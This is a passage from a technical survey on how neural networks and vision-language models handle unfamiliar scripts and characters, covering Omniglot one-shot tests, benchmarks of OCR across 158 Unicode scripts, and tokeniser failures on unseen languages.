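Zou and Kurtz describe deep networks as close to optimal at one-shot classification, and 10 errors in 400 trials leave little for this test to measure. Some recent work uses Omniglot for other questions. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), for example, compares how people and machines draw a new example of a character. But it trains its models on all but three characters of every alphabet, so the alphabets in its test are not new to them.

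Another approach is in-context learning, in which a network uses labelled examples supplied with the input, without changing its weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) tested this with a transformer, a network design that can relate any part of its input to any other. The training data contained 20 common Omniglot characters and 1,603 rare ones. The network at first learned to label the rare characters from the examples beside them, but with larger training sets it later lost this ability, probably because it had by then seen each rare character often enough to store the label in its weights, so using the examples no longer lowered the loss. More training data can therefore make a network worse at learning from examples, even as its score on the characters it has stored rises.

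### Reading with a key

Omniglot's one-shot task always includes the right answer among the 20 choices, so it never tests whether a system can tell that a character is missing from them. *Classifying the Unknown* (Simon, Mocaer and colleagues, 2025) describes a network called Rosetta that must also detect missing characters. Rosetta receives an image of some text and a key, a second image of symbols with their labels. For each symbol in the text, it outputs the matching position in the key or a special answer meaning "not in the key".

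Rosetta was trained on text made of random lowercase Latin letters in 4,000 computer fonts. The order of the symbols in the key changed every time, and the correct outputs changed with it, so the network couldn't memorise a label for each shape. Many keys left out some of the letters in the text, so the network was also trained to reject those letters.

Simon and colleagues tested Rosetta on Latin letters in 470 new fonts, on 100 fonts that replace letters with abstract symbols, and on words and proverbs in six languages, including Greek, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The error rate stayed below 10% in all three tests. Errors included both wrong matches and wrong decisions about whether a symbol is in the key.

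The result shows that a system can learn to reject symbols as part of learning to match them, but the task was much easier than reading handwriting. The researchers generated each key in the same font as the text, so a symbol had nearly the same shape in both, whereas in Omniglot two different people drew the images that have to match. The Chinese and Japanese characters may also have been less new to Rosetta than they seem. Its image-processing layers started with weights from Qwen2-VL, a large model whose training images and text probably included plenty of both scripts.

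Simon and colleagues also trained a network similar to Rosetta to output one of 26 fixed letters. On the new Latin fonts, its character error rate was 13.6%, against 6.5% for Rosetta with a complete key. But Rosetta had an advantage over this network, which had no key, because Rosetta's key showed every letter it needed in the same unfamiliar font as the text.

Similar work has begun on handwriting with vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together and answer in text. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) gives these models examples, on the expectation that their transcriptions will fall short without some adaptation.

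### What people can do with an unknown script

People can't name the letters of an unknown script, but they can match them. In tests on Omniglot, they matched new characters correctly in at least 95.5% of trials. A classifier trained to read digits can't name the letters either, and it has no output that means "these two are the same". It can only label each one as a digit, often with high confidence.

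People can also say they don't know a character, but the Omniglot experiment didn't measure this, because each participant had to choose one of the 20 images. If the experimenters had omitted the correct image from half the trials and allowed the answer "none of these", some people would surely have picked a similar character instead.

The human error rate of 4.5% is therefore a benchmark only for matching. Bayesian Program Learning and the networks in the table were also tested only on trials where one of the choices was right, so their results don't show how well they would recognize that none of the choices matches either.

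### Chinese characters from their parts

Matching against a key is practical for an alphabet of 24 or 50 letters, but less so for Chinese, which has thousands of characters in common use. A classifier can instead name the parts of each character. Most Chinese characters combine smaller components that also appear in others. The character 明 ("bright"), for example, consists of 日 and 月 side by side. A network can learn 日 from 时 and 月 from 肚 without seeing 明. If it outputs "日 on the left, 月 on the right", a dictionary that lists characters by their components can supply the character.

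For such a system, an unseen character is a new combination of known categories, so the label set no longer excludes it. The price is that several answers have to be right at once. If the network identified each component correctly 95% of the time, and the layout too, and if these errors were independent, it would get all three right for 明 only

$$0.95^3 \approx 85.7\%$$

of the time. The dictionary can repair some of these errors, because most combinations of components don't exist. It can't help if a component is itself missing from the training data. That is a new-category shift again, with components in place of characters.

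Strokes are a smaller unit, and a new character is unlikely to contain a new kind of stroke. But a list of strokes doesn't always identify a character. 土 ("earth") and 士 ("scholar") both consist of a horizontal stroke, a vertical one and another horizontal one, and differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer. To tell such characters apart, a system that reads strokes has to compare the image with printed versions of the characters that match, or measure the strokes as well as name them.

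Both approaches replace example images with a description of each category, a form of zero-shot learning. Prototypical networks can do this too. Snell and colleagues trained a second network to compute a prototype from a list of a bird's attributes, so the system could name species without labelled photographs of them. It did better than earlier methods, which had picked the right species from 50 unseen ones about half the time. In each case, someone must already have described the new categories in terms the system can already use, as a dictionary of Chinese components does for a rare Chinese character but not for θ.

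### Whether the structure has to be built in

Designers put knowledge of components and strokes into a system by hand, and researchers disagree about whether this is the right way to make machines learn from few examples. In 2019 Lake and colleagues acknowledged that the assumptions in Bayesian Program Learning were controversial, and cited commentaries by Botvinick and colleagues, Davis and Marcus, and Hansen and colleagues. The last commentary's title, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, fairly summarizes the main alternative, which is to let a system acquire such knowledge from earlier experience.

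Lake and colleagues argue that people never learn a character from scratch. They know how a pen moves and that characters consist of strokes, and a model that has this knowledge needs much less training. The best evidence for this is the test with five background alphabets, in which Bayesian Program Learning made about a seventh as many errors as the prototypical network. The program can also draw characters. When judges had to decide which of two sets of new drawings came from the program rather than from people, they were right only 52% of the time. Lake and colleagues noted in 2019 that no new method had attempted all five of their tasks, which include drawing new examples and inventing new characters.

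The critics have a good reply to the comparison with five alphabets, because the two methods didn't have equal experience. Bayesian Program Learning trained on recordings of pen movements as well as images, whereas the prototypical network had only the images. Five alphabets are a realistic limit on a person's experience of writing, but even someone who knows only one alphabet has spent years looking at other things, while the network started with random weights.

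Polis and Ilin's results also support the critics. Their network has no built-in strokes, but it performed nearly as well as Bayesian Program Learning when trained on five alphabets and rotated copies of the characters. Lake and colleagues object to the rotated copies because people learn without thousands of extra characters. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to explain how people learn, but it matters less for building a system that recognizes characters, since rotating an image takes very little computation and requires no new handwriting.

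Built-in knowledge of strokes is also of little use outside writing and drawing. Prototypical networks can be trained on any kind of image, but they do much worse on photographs than on characters. In tests with five unseen categories of photographs, Snell and colleagues' network was 49.4% accurate with one example per category and 68.2% accurate with five. With five unseen Omniglot characters, it was 98.8% and 99.7% accurate.

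Other results support building in some structure. Polis and Ilin also trained a version of their network on pen coordinates instead of images. Its error rate was 14.5% with 30 alphabets and 55.3% with five, so access to pen movements can't by itself explain why Bayesian Program Learning does so well. Their better network also has built-in structure, because it is designed to compare the parts of two images. Zou and Kurtz assume only that a character consists of a few patches of ink in particular places, and their method reached 71.0% accuracy within one alphabet without training on any other. Lake and colleagues' 2015 baseline, an older method that compares the positions of ink points, reached 61.2%.

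A network with a suitable design can match new characters without a stroke model if it trains on 30 alphabets. With only five alphabets, the network needed rotated copies to come close. The evidence is weaker for the critics' broader claim that a system can learn all the structure it needs, because the networks that match characters best don't attempt the drawing tasks. Zou and Kurtz attempted them with a method that needs no recordings of pen movements, and 20 judges told its drawings from human ones only 52% of the time. This suggests that a much simpler model than Bayesian Program Learning can produce convincing characters, although the simpler model still relies on assumptions its designers chose.

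## Large pre-trained models on rare scripts and concepts

If training on 30 alphabets helps a network match the characters of another, training on much of the web might leave very few characters or objects that a model has never seen. Vision-language models are trained on close to that much data. They also answer in text instead of choosing from a fixed list, so they can output "θ" if they have learned to. But the web contains far more Latin text than Cherokee, and far more photographs of dogs than of most insects, so these models may still fail on characters and objects that are rare online.

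### CLIP and the frequency of concepts

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was an early test of web-scale training. It learned from 400 million images and their captions. CLIP converts an image into a list of features $h$ and a phrase into a list $t$ of the same length, and training makes the two lists similar when the phrase is the image's own caption. To sort images into categories, a user writes one phrase for each, such as "a photo of the digit 7", and CLIP computes

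$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h,\,t_j)/\tau}},$$

where cos measures how closely the two lists agree in direction and $\tau$ is a small constant. New categories need only new phrases, but like the digit reader, CLIP always picks one from the list. With two phrases and $\tau = 0.01$, a lead of just 0.05 in similarity gives 99.3% confidence.

Radford and colleagues reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that their model, CLIP, classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as an ordinary network trained on ImageNet's labels, but was only 88% accurate on MNIST, the standard digit test. A weighted sum of pixels had reached 91.6% in LeCun and colleagues' 1995 comparison. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training images and found almost none that resembled MNIST digits, so MNIST was a shift in appearance for CLIP.

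In 2024 Udandarao and colleagues looked for a general rule behind such results, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in five collections of training images and captions, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency $f$:

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f.$$

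If $b$ were 10 points, raising accuracy on a concept from 60% to 90% would take 1,000 times as many examples. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how similar the training and test images were.

Later work qualifies this rule. Wen and colleagues, in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that uneven category frequencies harm CLIP less than they harm classifiers trained on fixed labels. Each of CLIP's training steps involves only some of the categories, which keeps the common ones from dominating. Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data and could predict its accuracy from how often each object occurred separately. CLIP can therefore still do well on a new combination if the objects in it are common.

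### 158 scripts in one test

Scripts are easier to survey than other concepts because the Unicode standard lists them. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 158 of the 172 scripts in Unicode. It tested optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of images of text into typed text. The researchers drew real sentences, preferably 30 to 100 characters long, in computer fonts on a white background, and asked each model to transcribe each image without comment. They used 4,000 sentences in Latin script, 400 in each of a few other common scripts, and at most 100 in each of the rest.

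The main score is the share of sentences with a character error rate of at most 5%. The researchers ignored spaces, capped the error rate at 100%, and took the best of four versions of each output: unchanged, reversed, in lower case, and without combining marks such as accents. They grouped the scripts by how common each is on the web.

| Scripts | Average of the 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
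| Latin | 87.6% | 95.3% |
| Arabic, Chinese, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek, Hebrew, Japanese, Korean and Thai | 60.0% | 82.7% |
| The other 148 | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Kargaran and colleagues describe the fall from 60.0% to 2.3% as a sharp discontinuity and suggest that a model either has enough exposure to a script or doesn't. The cut-off of 5% makes any such fall look sharper. Suppose a sentence has 40 characters, so at most two may be wrong, and a model reads each character correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that the sentence passes is

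$$q^{40} + 40\,(1-q)\,q^{39} + 780\,(1-q)^2 q^{38},$$

which is 99% for $q$ = 99%, 68% for $q$ = 95% and under 1% for $q$ = 80%. A moderate loss of accuracy on single characters can therefore bring the score close to zero.

But average error rates show that most failures are far from the cut-off. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model with the best overall result, had a character error rate of 0.9% on Latin, 3.0% on the nine common scripts and 79.0% on the other 148.

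The 7.7% figure averages very different results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read between 63% and 99% of the sentences in 12 of the 148 scripts, between 1% and 32% in six, and none in the remaining 130. Its average for the 12 was about 85%, slightly higher than for the nine common scripts. The sharp break in accuracy therefore falls within the group of 148, and a script's share of the web doesn't predict exactly where.

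Results for individual scripts also differ greatly between models. The table gives the share of sentences that four of them read within the cut-off.

| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 93.5% | 90.2% | 1.0% | 65.8% |
| Arabic | 58.8% | 63.2% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| Tamil | 99% | 88% | 98% | 73% |
| Armenian | 97% | 93% | 0% | 1% |
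| Tibetan | 19% | 76% | 81% | 0% |
| Odia (eastern India) | 82% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Thaana (the Maldives) | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Cherokee | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and dots.ocr, a much smaller model specialised in documents, have the same average of 7.7%, but one reads Odia well and the other reads Thaana well, so neither script is too hard for current methods. The most likely cause is a difference in the models' training data.

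The results for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 support this explanation, but they also show that how common a script is online doesn't fully predict performance. The model read 81% of the Tibetan sentences but only 1% of those in Devanagari, which is far more common online. Kargaran and colleagues conclude that performance broadly follows how much of a script was in a model's training data. However, they group scripts by how common they are on the web, and developers can add training data for a script that is rare there.

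### How far to trust the numbers

For 68 of the 158 scripts, Kargaran and colleagues found fewer than 100 sentences, and for two they found only one. Each script counts equally in the averages, so a script with one sentence affects them as much as Khmer, which has 100. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read none of the sentences in these 68 scripts, all of which are among the 148. Removing them would raise its average on that group from 7.7% to about 14%, which would not change the conclusion. Even with 100 sentences, a model that scores zero could have a true success rate of up to about 3%.

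Font coverage is another weakness. The researchers had 1,907 font families for Latin but a median of one for the 148 rarer scripts, so many results are based on a single typeface. They also drew Mongolian horizontally, although it is normally written vertically.

Clean rendered text is probably easier for models to read than a scanned page. Adding paper texture, faded ink and distortion lowered GPT-4.1's success rate on Latin from 83.2% to roughly 72%, a relative drop of 13.8%. olmOCR-2's rate fell from 90.5% to roughly 73%, a relative drop of 19.7%, which nearly eliminated its lead.

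### Answers in the wrong script

Kargaran and colleagues also sorted the outputs by script. Averaged over models and scripts, 12.5% were in the right script, 68.4% were in a wrong one and 6.0% were empty. The other 13.1% belonged to no script, such as long runs of digits or punctuation. For 103 of the 158 scripts, no model produced any output in the right script.

When models used the wrong script, it was often a more familiar one related to the correct script. They tended to transcribe Syriac as Arabic, Coptic as Greek, and Newa, a script of Nepal, as Devanagari. Other errors involved unrelated scripts. Models usually transcribed Ogham, an early Irish script made of notches along a line, as Latin, and the most common wrong output for Hebrew was Thai.

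This resembles the digit reader's behaviour with a letter A, but the design of these models doesn't force it. They can return an empty answer or write that they don't know the script, although the instruction to transcribe without comment may have discouraged such remarks. The outputs of dots.ocr were empty in 42.1% of cases, half of those in which it failed to produce the right script. It rarely returned nothing for text it could read, since 99.5% of its outputs for Latin text were in Latin script. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 each returned empty outputs in fewer than 1% of cases.

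An output in the wrong script may still contain some correct information. Gujarati letters correspond closely to Devanagari ones, so a model that writes a Gujarati sentence in Devanagari could get every sound right and still have an error rate near 100%. Kargaran and colleagues describe such outputs as invented text, but their scores don't distinguish faithful transliteration from invention. Hasan and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale with Bengali land records, where correct values written in Western digits counted as mistakes.

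Checking the script of the output would catch only some of the errors. All of GPT-4.1's outputs for Ethiopic text were in Ethiopic script, but none was within the 5% cut-off. The same was true of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's outputs for Thaana text. A user who can't read the script would have no obvious reason to doubt these transcriptions.

### Hints and examples in the prompt

Kargaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 can recognize the shapes of rare characters but fails to identify their script. They gave it the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image, in Unicode order. They excluded texts of fewer than ten characters, where the list would reveal too much of the answer. Accuracy stayed the same for 125 of the remaining 149 scripts, rose for 21 and fell for three, with an average gain of 0.7 points.

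Chinese gained the most, more than 20 points. GPT-4.1 had tended to replace rare Chinese characters with common ones, and the list ruled out many of those substitutes. A few rare scripts, such as Coptic, rose from almost nothing to between 5% and 10%. For most rare scripts, then, identifying the script wasn't the main obstacle.

The hint gave the characters as typed text, though, and didn't show what they look like. It could help a model that had already linked each typed character to its shape, but it couldn't teach that link. A fairer test of learning from the prompt would show an image of each character next to its typed form, as in the keys that Simon and colleagues trained their Rosetta network to use.

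*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli et al., 2021) gave a general model an easier version of the test. The model saw a few photographs labelled with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", then had to name another photograph. With two invented words, it did better than guessing but was far from reliable. The photographs showed ordinary ImageNet categories, so the model only had to attach new names to features it already had. That is easier than learning to recognise a new kind of object or letter.

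### Tests of newer models

GlotOCR Bench tested two commercial models, GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, and a lightweight version of Gemini, so its results can't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 read 158 scripts. Other tests include stronger models but far fewer scripts.

*CC-OCR V2* (2026) tests models on 32 sets of text in different languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 94.4, but models outside the leading group were much less accurate on less common scripts and languages. GPT-5.5's results were uneven, especially on Arabic and several rarer languages. Rarity can't explain every low score, since Claude Opus 4.8 did badly on the Chinese and English sets. *METATR* (2026) found that large commercial models were the most consistent across languages, with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 ahead on most scripts.

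Specialised models can do better on rarer scripts. In *MORE* (2026), a comparison of document-reading models, HunyuanOCR had the best overall score, but dots.ocr scored highest on a group of less common scripts, with 84.1. Two other small models scored below 60 on that group.

An average over languages can hide a model's failure on rare scripts. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) tested dots.ocr on rendered sentences in more than 200 languages and 31 scripts and found an average character error rate of 7.9%, which fell to 5.7% after rerunning cases in which the model repeated itself endlessly. In GlotOCR Bench, the same model had an error rate of 82.6% on the 148 rarer scripts. The two results are compatible because many of the 200 languages use the Latin alphabet and each language counts equally in the average. The 31 scripts also have enough modern text to have been included in a translation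 test.

Models can also misread rare characters within a common script. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) tested six text-recognition systems on archival documents in Lakota, a Native American language that uses Latin letters with added marks. Their error rates ranged from 15.7% to 32.6%, and most errors were missing marks on otherwise correct letters. A model that drops these marks can still score well on English, which rarely uses them.

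### Adding a script by training

If missing training data is the cause, training on examples of a rare script should fix the failure. *UniLipi* (2026), which describes a model that reads historical Indian manuscripts, tests this directly. The researchers pre-trained one version on ten scripts and another on 13, then trained both further on manuscripts in scripts that only the second had already seen. On Sharada, an old script of Kashmir, the ten-script version had an error rate of 5.5% and the 13-script version 5.2%. On Grantha, from southern India, the rates were 12.6% and 12.4%. In GlotOCR Bench, no model had even answered in either script. Once a model has been trained on examples of a script and on related scripts, earlier pre-training on the script itself seems to add little.

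Small amounts of data are not always enough. *FTibSuite* (2026) reports that mixing about 30,000 Tibetan examples into the wider training of a vision-language model did not effectively improve its reading, and its error rate was still 28%. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 read 81% of the Tibetan sentences in GlotOCR Bench almost perfectly. The test images differ, but models can evidently learn to read Tibetan, so the first model's weaker result was probably due to the amount of data or the way it was mixed in.

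Many scripts have no labelled page images. In *From Zero to OCR*, Iqbal, Malik and Pervaiz (2026) trained a reader for Kashmiri on images they generated from ordinary text in four fonts. Kashmiri has about 6.8 million speakers and uses an extended Arabic script with additional vowel marks. None of six widely used OCR products supports it. The researchers first adapted a model trained on Arabic handwriting, but its error rate was about 79%. A network that reads one word at a time and isn't trained to predict the next character did much better.

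| Test material | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Words held out from training | 0.4% |
| Artificial pages | 10.0% |
| Pages rendered by a web browser | 13.5% |
| Pages of a printed book | 18.5% |
| Damaged historical documents | 49.8% |

The new script is now in the training data, but a shift in appearance still raises the error rate from 10.0% to 49.8%. Appearance probably matters in the same way for GlotOCR Bench, which uses rendered sentences, so a score of 97% on Armenian may be a poor guide to accuracy on old Armenian books.

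Generated images can also be wrong without anyone noticing. A common program for preparing Arabic text deleted the Kashmiri vowel marks before drawing the images, so the correct answers contained marks that the images lacked. Fixing this lowered the error rate from 35.2% to 10.2% without changing the model that read the images. Kargaran and colleagues checked for such faults by inspecting ten images per script.

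### Reading and guessing in Greek and Arabic

Even a model that can read a script may guess part of the text. Vision-language models generate text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the preceding text as well as the image. This context helps when a smudged word could be "house" or "hoase", but it can also lead the model to write "house" when the page really says "hoase".

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, looked for this behaviour in old printed editions containing 1,966 lines of Ancient Greek and 3,197 of Arabic. They compared five vision-language models with two traditional OCR programs, Kraken and Tesseract. Kraken had been trained on similar editions, and Tesseract mainly on artificial or modern print.

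Ordinary error rates did not separate the vision-language models from conventional OCR systems such as Kraken and Tesseract. In Greek, Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR both had a median error rate of 4.1%, and Tesseract, at 7.5%, was worse than most of the vision-language models. In Arabic, Kraken was best at 3.1% and Tesseract worst at 24.6%. Some failures, such as endless repetition and Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines, occurred only in the vision-language models.

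To separate reading from guessing, the researchers altered the text, rendered it clearly and treated the altered version as the correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points the median error rate rose under the strongest alterations.

| Alteration | Vision-language models | Traditional readers |
|---|---|---|
| Greek, words reordered | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| Arabic, words reordered | 0.0 to 1.7 | −0.4 to 0.0 |
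| Greek, characters altered | 12.6 to 42.5 | 2.8 to 6.1 |
| Arabic, characters altered | 10.6 to 26.2 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Changing characters reduced every vision-language model's accuracy more than either traditional reader's. Reordering whole words did little harm, so the models seem to rely more on normal spelling than on normal word order. Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that the models may instead be reading the altered words as written but making mistakes because the letter sequences are unfamiliar. A rise in errors doesn't show whether the models replaced the altered words with normal ones.

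A further analysis tested whether wrong words came from the image by removing it. If a model gives a wrong word a probability of 80% with the image and 75% without it, the image had little effect. If the probability drops from 80% to 1%, the model must have relied on something in the image. For Greek, the researchers compared mistakes that replaced one word with another against confusions of similar-looking characters. In olmOCR-2, the word replacements depended less on the image than the character confusions did, as one would expect if the model were guessing. In Qwen3-VL-8B they depended more on it, and a smaller Qwen model showed no clear difference. Two models can therefore make the same kind of mistake for different reasons, and a fluent wrong word isn't proof that a model ignored the image.

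No single remedy worked in both scripts. One remedy prevented the models from writing any characters outside the expected script. In Arabic it barely changed the error rate of most models, but in Greek it raised the error rates of the two Qwen models by 62 and 75 points. Under this restriction, the smaller Qwen model could use only 769 pieces of text in Greek, compared with 4,197 in Arabic. That may explain part of the increase in errors, though another model failed badly in Arabic with 3,426 pieces available.

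Two other remedies, M3ID and VCD, change the model's probabilities to favour text that depends on the image. M3ID lowered the Qwen models' error rates in Greek by 1.1 and 1.7 points but raised them in Arabic by 7.8 and 2.9. VCD helped in Arabic and made no significant difference in Greek. A designer who tested only on Greek could easily choose a remedy that makes Arabic worse.

### Familiar characters in an unfamiliar form

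Large models can also fail to read common characters if they look strange enough. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, cut the characters of 100 Chinese idioms in half and joined halves of different characters. They also split 100 English words in half and printed one half over the other in a different colour. Ten people read everything correctly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 identified at most about 5% of the idioms, and no model identified more than 20% of the words.

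Newer models still struggle with a related kind of image. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, collected 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, in which people had hidden web addresses or slogans in the broad pattern of light and dark. A person can read the hidden text by squinting or stepping back. Six people scored 98.6 for similarity to the correct text, where 100 is a perfect match. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 24.4, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.3.

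The models often reported that the image contained no text, wrongly rejecting an input that belongs to known categories. The images came from a content-moderation system that had missed such text, so they are probably harder for models than a random sample of images with hidden text.

Peng and colleagues studied the cause in Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 26.5. Linear probes on its image features could detect whether a picture contained hidden text with an AUROC of at least 95.6%, but the best AUROC for identifying which of ten Chinese characters it contained was 71.8%. The features therefore indicated the presence of text much better than its content. Blurring away the fine texture helped a great deal. Adding a copy of the picture at one-eighth of its width and height raised the score to 59.0 with no training.

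The researchers then trained the model to do without the small copy. They used a frozen version of the same model as a teacher, which received the original picture $x$, the small copy $v$ and the correct text $c$. The student received only $x$ and wrote an answer $\hat y$. Training reduced the difference between the two models' probabilities for each next piece of that answer:

$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,v,c,\hat y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\bigr).$$

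JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal, and $\hat y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written. The teacher's probabilities also show which wrong characters are plausible, which a correct transcription doesn't. The next table compares the results with those of ordinary training on correct transcriptions, and includes two general tests of reading documents and text in images.

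| Qwen3.5-9B | Hidden text | DocVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5 | 95.9 | 879 |
| With a small copy of each picture, no training | 59.0 | 95.4 | 834 |
| After ordinary training | 72.5 | 64.7 | 722 |
| After training with the teacher | 88.6 | 93.0 | 833 |

Most of the improvement required changes to the image features. Training only the part of the model that produces text raised the score to just 29.3, while training only the part that processes images raised it to 71.1. Afterwards, the best AUROC for identifying the Chinese characters was 97.5%.

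Training on about 3,500 artificial images of hidden text, along with some general examples, was enough to fix much of a failure that web-scale training had left. The improvement carried over only partly to hidden text from other sources. On HC-Bench, a separate collection, the score rose from 1.8 to 44.6, so the model still failed on more than half of that material. The model also lost some accuracy on ordinary documents, though much less than it did with ordinary training.

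## Text classifiers on unfamiliar languages, scripts and topics

A computer stores each typed character as a number, so a classifier that sorts messages by language, topic or harmfulness doesn't have to recognise the shape of a θ in an image. It can still fail on an unfamiliar script, sometimes before the network has computed anything.

### From characters to tokens

Most neural networks for text work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, and the network looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Suppose the vocabulary contains "un", "read" and "able", as well as each letter of the Latin alphabet. The tokeniser then splits "unreadable" into three tokens, and it can split a name that isn't in the vocabulary, such as "Xhosa", into individual letters.

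If a tokeniser's vocabulary has no characters from Ethiopic, the script of Amharic, it replaces both ሰላም ("peace") and ጦርነት ("war") with the same "unknown" token. The network receives identical input for both words and must give them the same label. If 60 harmless messages and 40 threats all become the same row of three unknown tokens, no classifier using this tokeniser can label more than 60 of the 100 correctly. More labelled Amharic doesn't help, because the tokeniser removes the information before it reaches the network's first layer. A digit reader that ignores some detail of a letter, by contrast, can learn to use it, because the detail is still in the image.

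Many newer language models avoid the unknown symbol by falling back to bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and the standard text encoding writes every character as one to four bytes. The three characters of ሰላም become 225, 136, 176, then 225, 136, 139, then 225, 136, 157. A vocabulary that includes all 256 bytes can therefore represent any text without loss.

But if these nine bytes were rare in a network's training data, the network has had little chance to learn that they mean "peace". Georgian and Khmer letters also begin with byte 225, so that byte's embedding depends mostly on whichever of these scripts is common in the training data. Falling back to bytes makes the script learnable, but the network still needs training text in that script.

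### Multilingual BERT and the unknown symbol

The damage done by unknown symbols is clearest in tests of multilingual BERT, an older language model that Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *UNKs Everywhere*, built a separate vocabulary for each of several languages and counted the entries that multilingual BERT could not assemble from its own pieces. For most languages in familiar scripts, the share was 7% or less. For five languages in scripts absent from its training data, it ranged from 66% for Tibetan to 86% for Amharic. (These are shares of vocabulary entries, so the shares of words in ordinary text may differ.)

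They then tested named entity recognition, in which a classifier marks the words that belong to the name of a person, place or organisation. They trained it on labelled text in English, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic and applied it to other languages without any labelled examples. The usual score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the classifier's labels that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true cases it finds:

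$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A precision of 80% and a recall of 60% give an F1 of 68.6%. The table shows the average F1 for three languages in multilingual BERT's training data (Georgian, Urdu and Hindi) and for the five languages in unseen scripts.

| Adaptation to the new language | Languages in the training data | Languages in unseen scripts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 6.6% |
| Small added layers trained on its Wikipedia, old vocabulary | 60.6% | 18.9% |
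| The same with a new vocabulary | 64.5% | 52.5% |

Extra training with the old vocabulary helped little on the unseen scripts, as expected if most words reach the network as the same symbol. A new vocabulary raised performance on these languages almost to the level familiar languages reached without adaptation.

Pfeiffer and colleagues warn that names may make the improvement look larger than it is. Text in other scripts often contains names in Latin letters, which the classifier may know from its training languages. They also tested whether a model could link each Amharic word to the word it depends on grammatically. With the new vocabulary, the share of words linked correctly rose from 10.1% to 34.0%, but the share both linked and labelled correctly rose only from 3.8% to 9.9%.

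### When the script hides a related language

A model can also do badly on a language whose script is in its vocabulary. In *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning*, Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) studied 15 languages absent from multilingual BERT's training data, with labelled examples in each. The model did well on Faroese, which resembles other Scandinavian languages and shares their script. It correctly labelled the part of speech of 96.3% of Faroese words, compared with 95.4% for an older type of network. At recognising names in Uyghur, however, its F1 was 24.3%, compared with 53.8% for an older network.

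Uyghur is related to Turkish, which the model had been trained on, but is written in Arabic script rather than Latin. Muller and colleagues therefore wrote rules to respell Uyghur in Latin letters, following Turkish conventions. They did the same for Sorani Kurdish and used standard transliteration software for other languages. The table gives the F1 for recognizing names after further training on unlabelled text in each language.

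| Language and usual script | Usual script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur (Arabic) | 34.7% | 55.2% |
| Sorani Kurdish (Arabic) | 75.6% | 82.7% |
| Meadow Mari (Cyrillic) | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| Mingrelian (Georgian) | 68.4% | 62.6% |

Mingrelian did worse in Latin letters, probably because its closest relative in the training data, Georgian, shares its usual script. The score for Arabic, which the model already handled well, fell from 87.8% to 80.9% when the text was converted to Latin letters. Latin letters therefore have no general advantage. Transliteration seems to help when it makes a new language look like a related one that the model already handles well.

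Unknown symbols may still explain part of the gain for Uyghur. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that 30% of vocabulary entries were unknown in Sindhi, which also uses the Arabic script but has letters that Arabic lacks. Uyghur has such letters too, and respelling them would restore information as well as reveal the resemblance to Turkish. The size of the gain is also uncertain for labelling Uyghur parts of speech. Muller and colleagues report a gain of 12.5 points, based on a score of 77.3% in the usual script, but another table in the same paper gives that score as 88.4%, which would reduce the gain to 1.4 points.

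### Naming the language of a web page

Before developers can train a model on Uyghur or Amharic text, they have to find that text on the web. They usually use a language identifier, a classifier with one label per language. Many identifiers average the embeddings of words and short letter sequences, then compute a logit for each language and apply softmax, much as the digit reader does in its final step. They are also closed-set classifiers, so they label program code, garbled characters and unlisted languages as one of the languages on their list.

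Language identifiers that score well on test data can do much worse on web text. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained an identifier on 1,629 languages that reached a median F1 of 97.9% on held-out text. They then ran a 224-language version, with a median F1 of 96.8%, on about 100 billion web documents. Speakers of the languages, or of closely related ones, checked samples from 17 of the resulting collections. In the median collection, only 5.5% of the sentences were in the right language.

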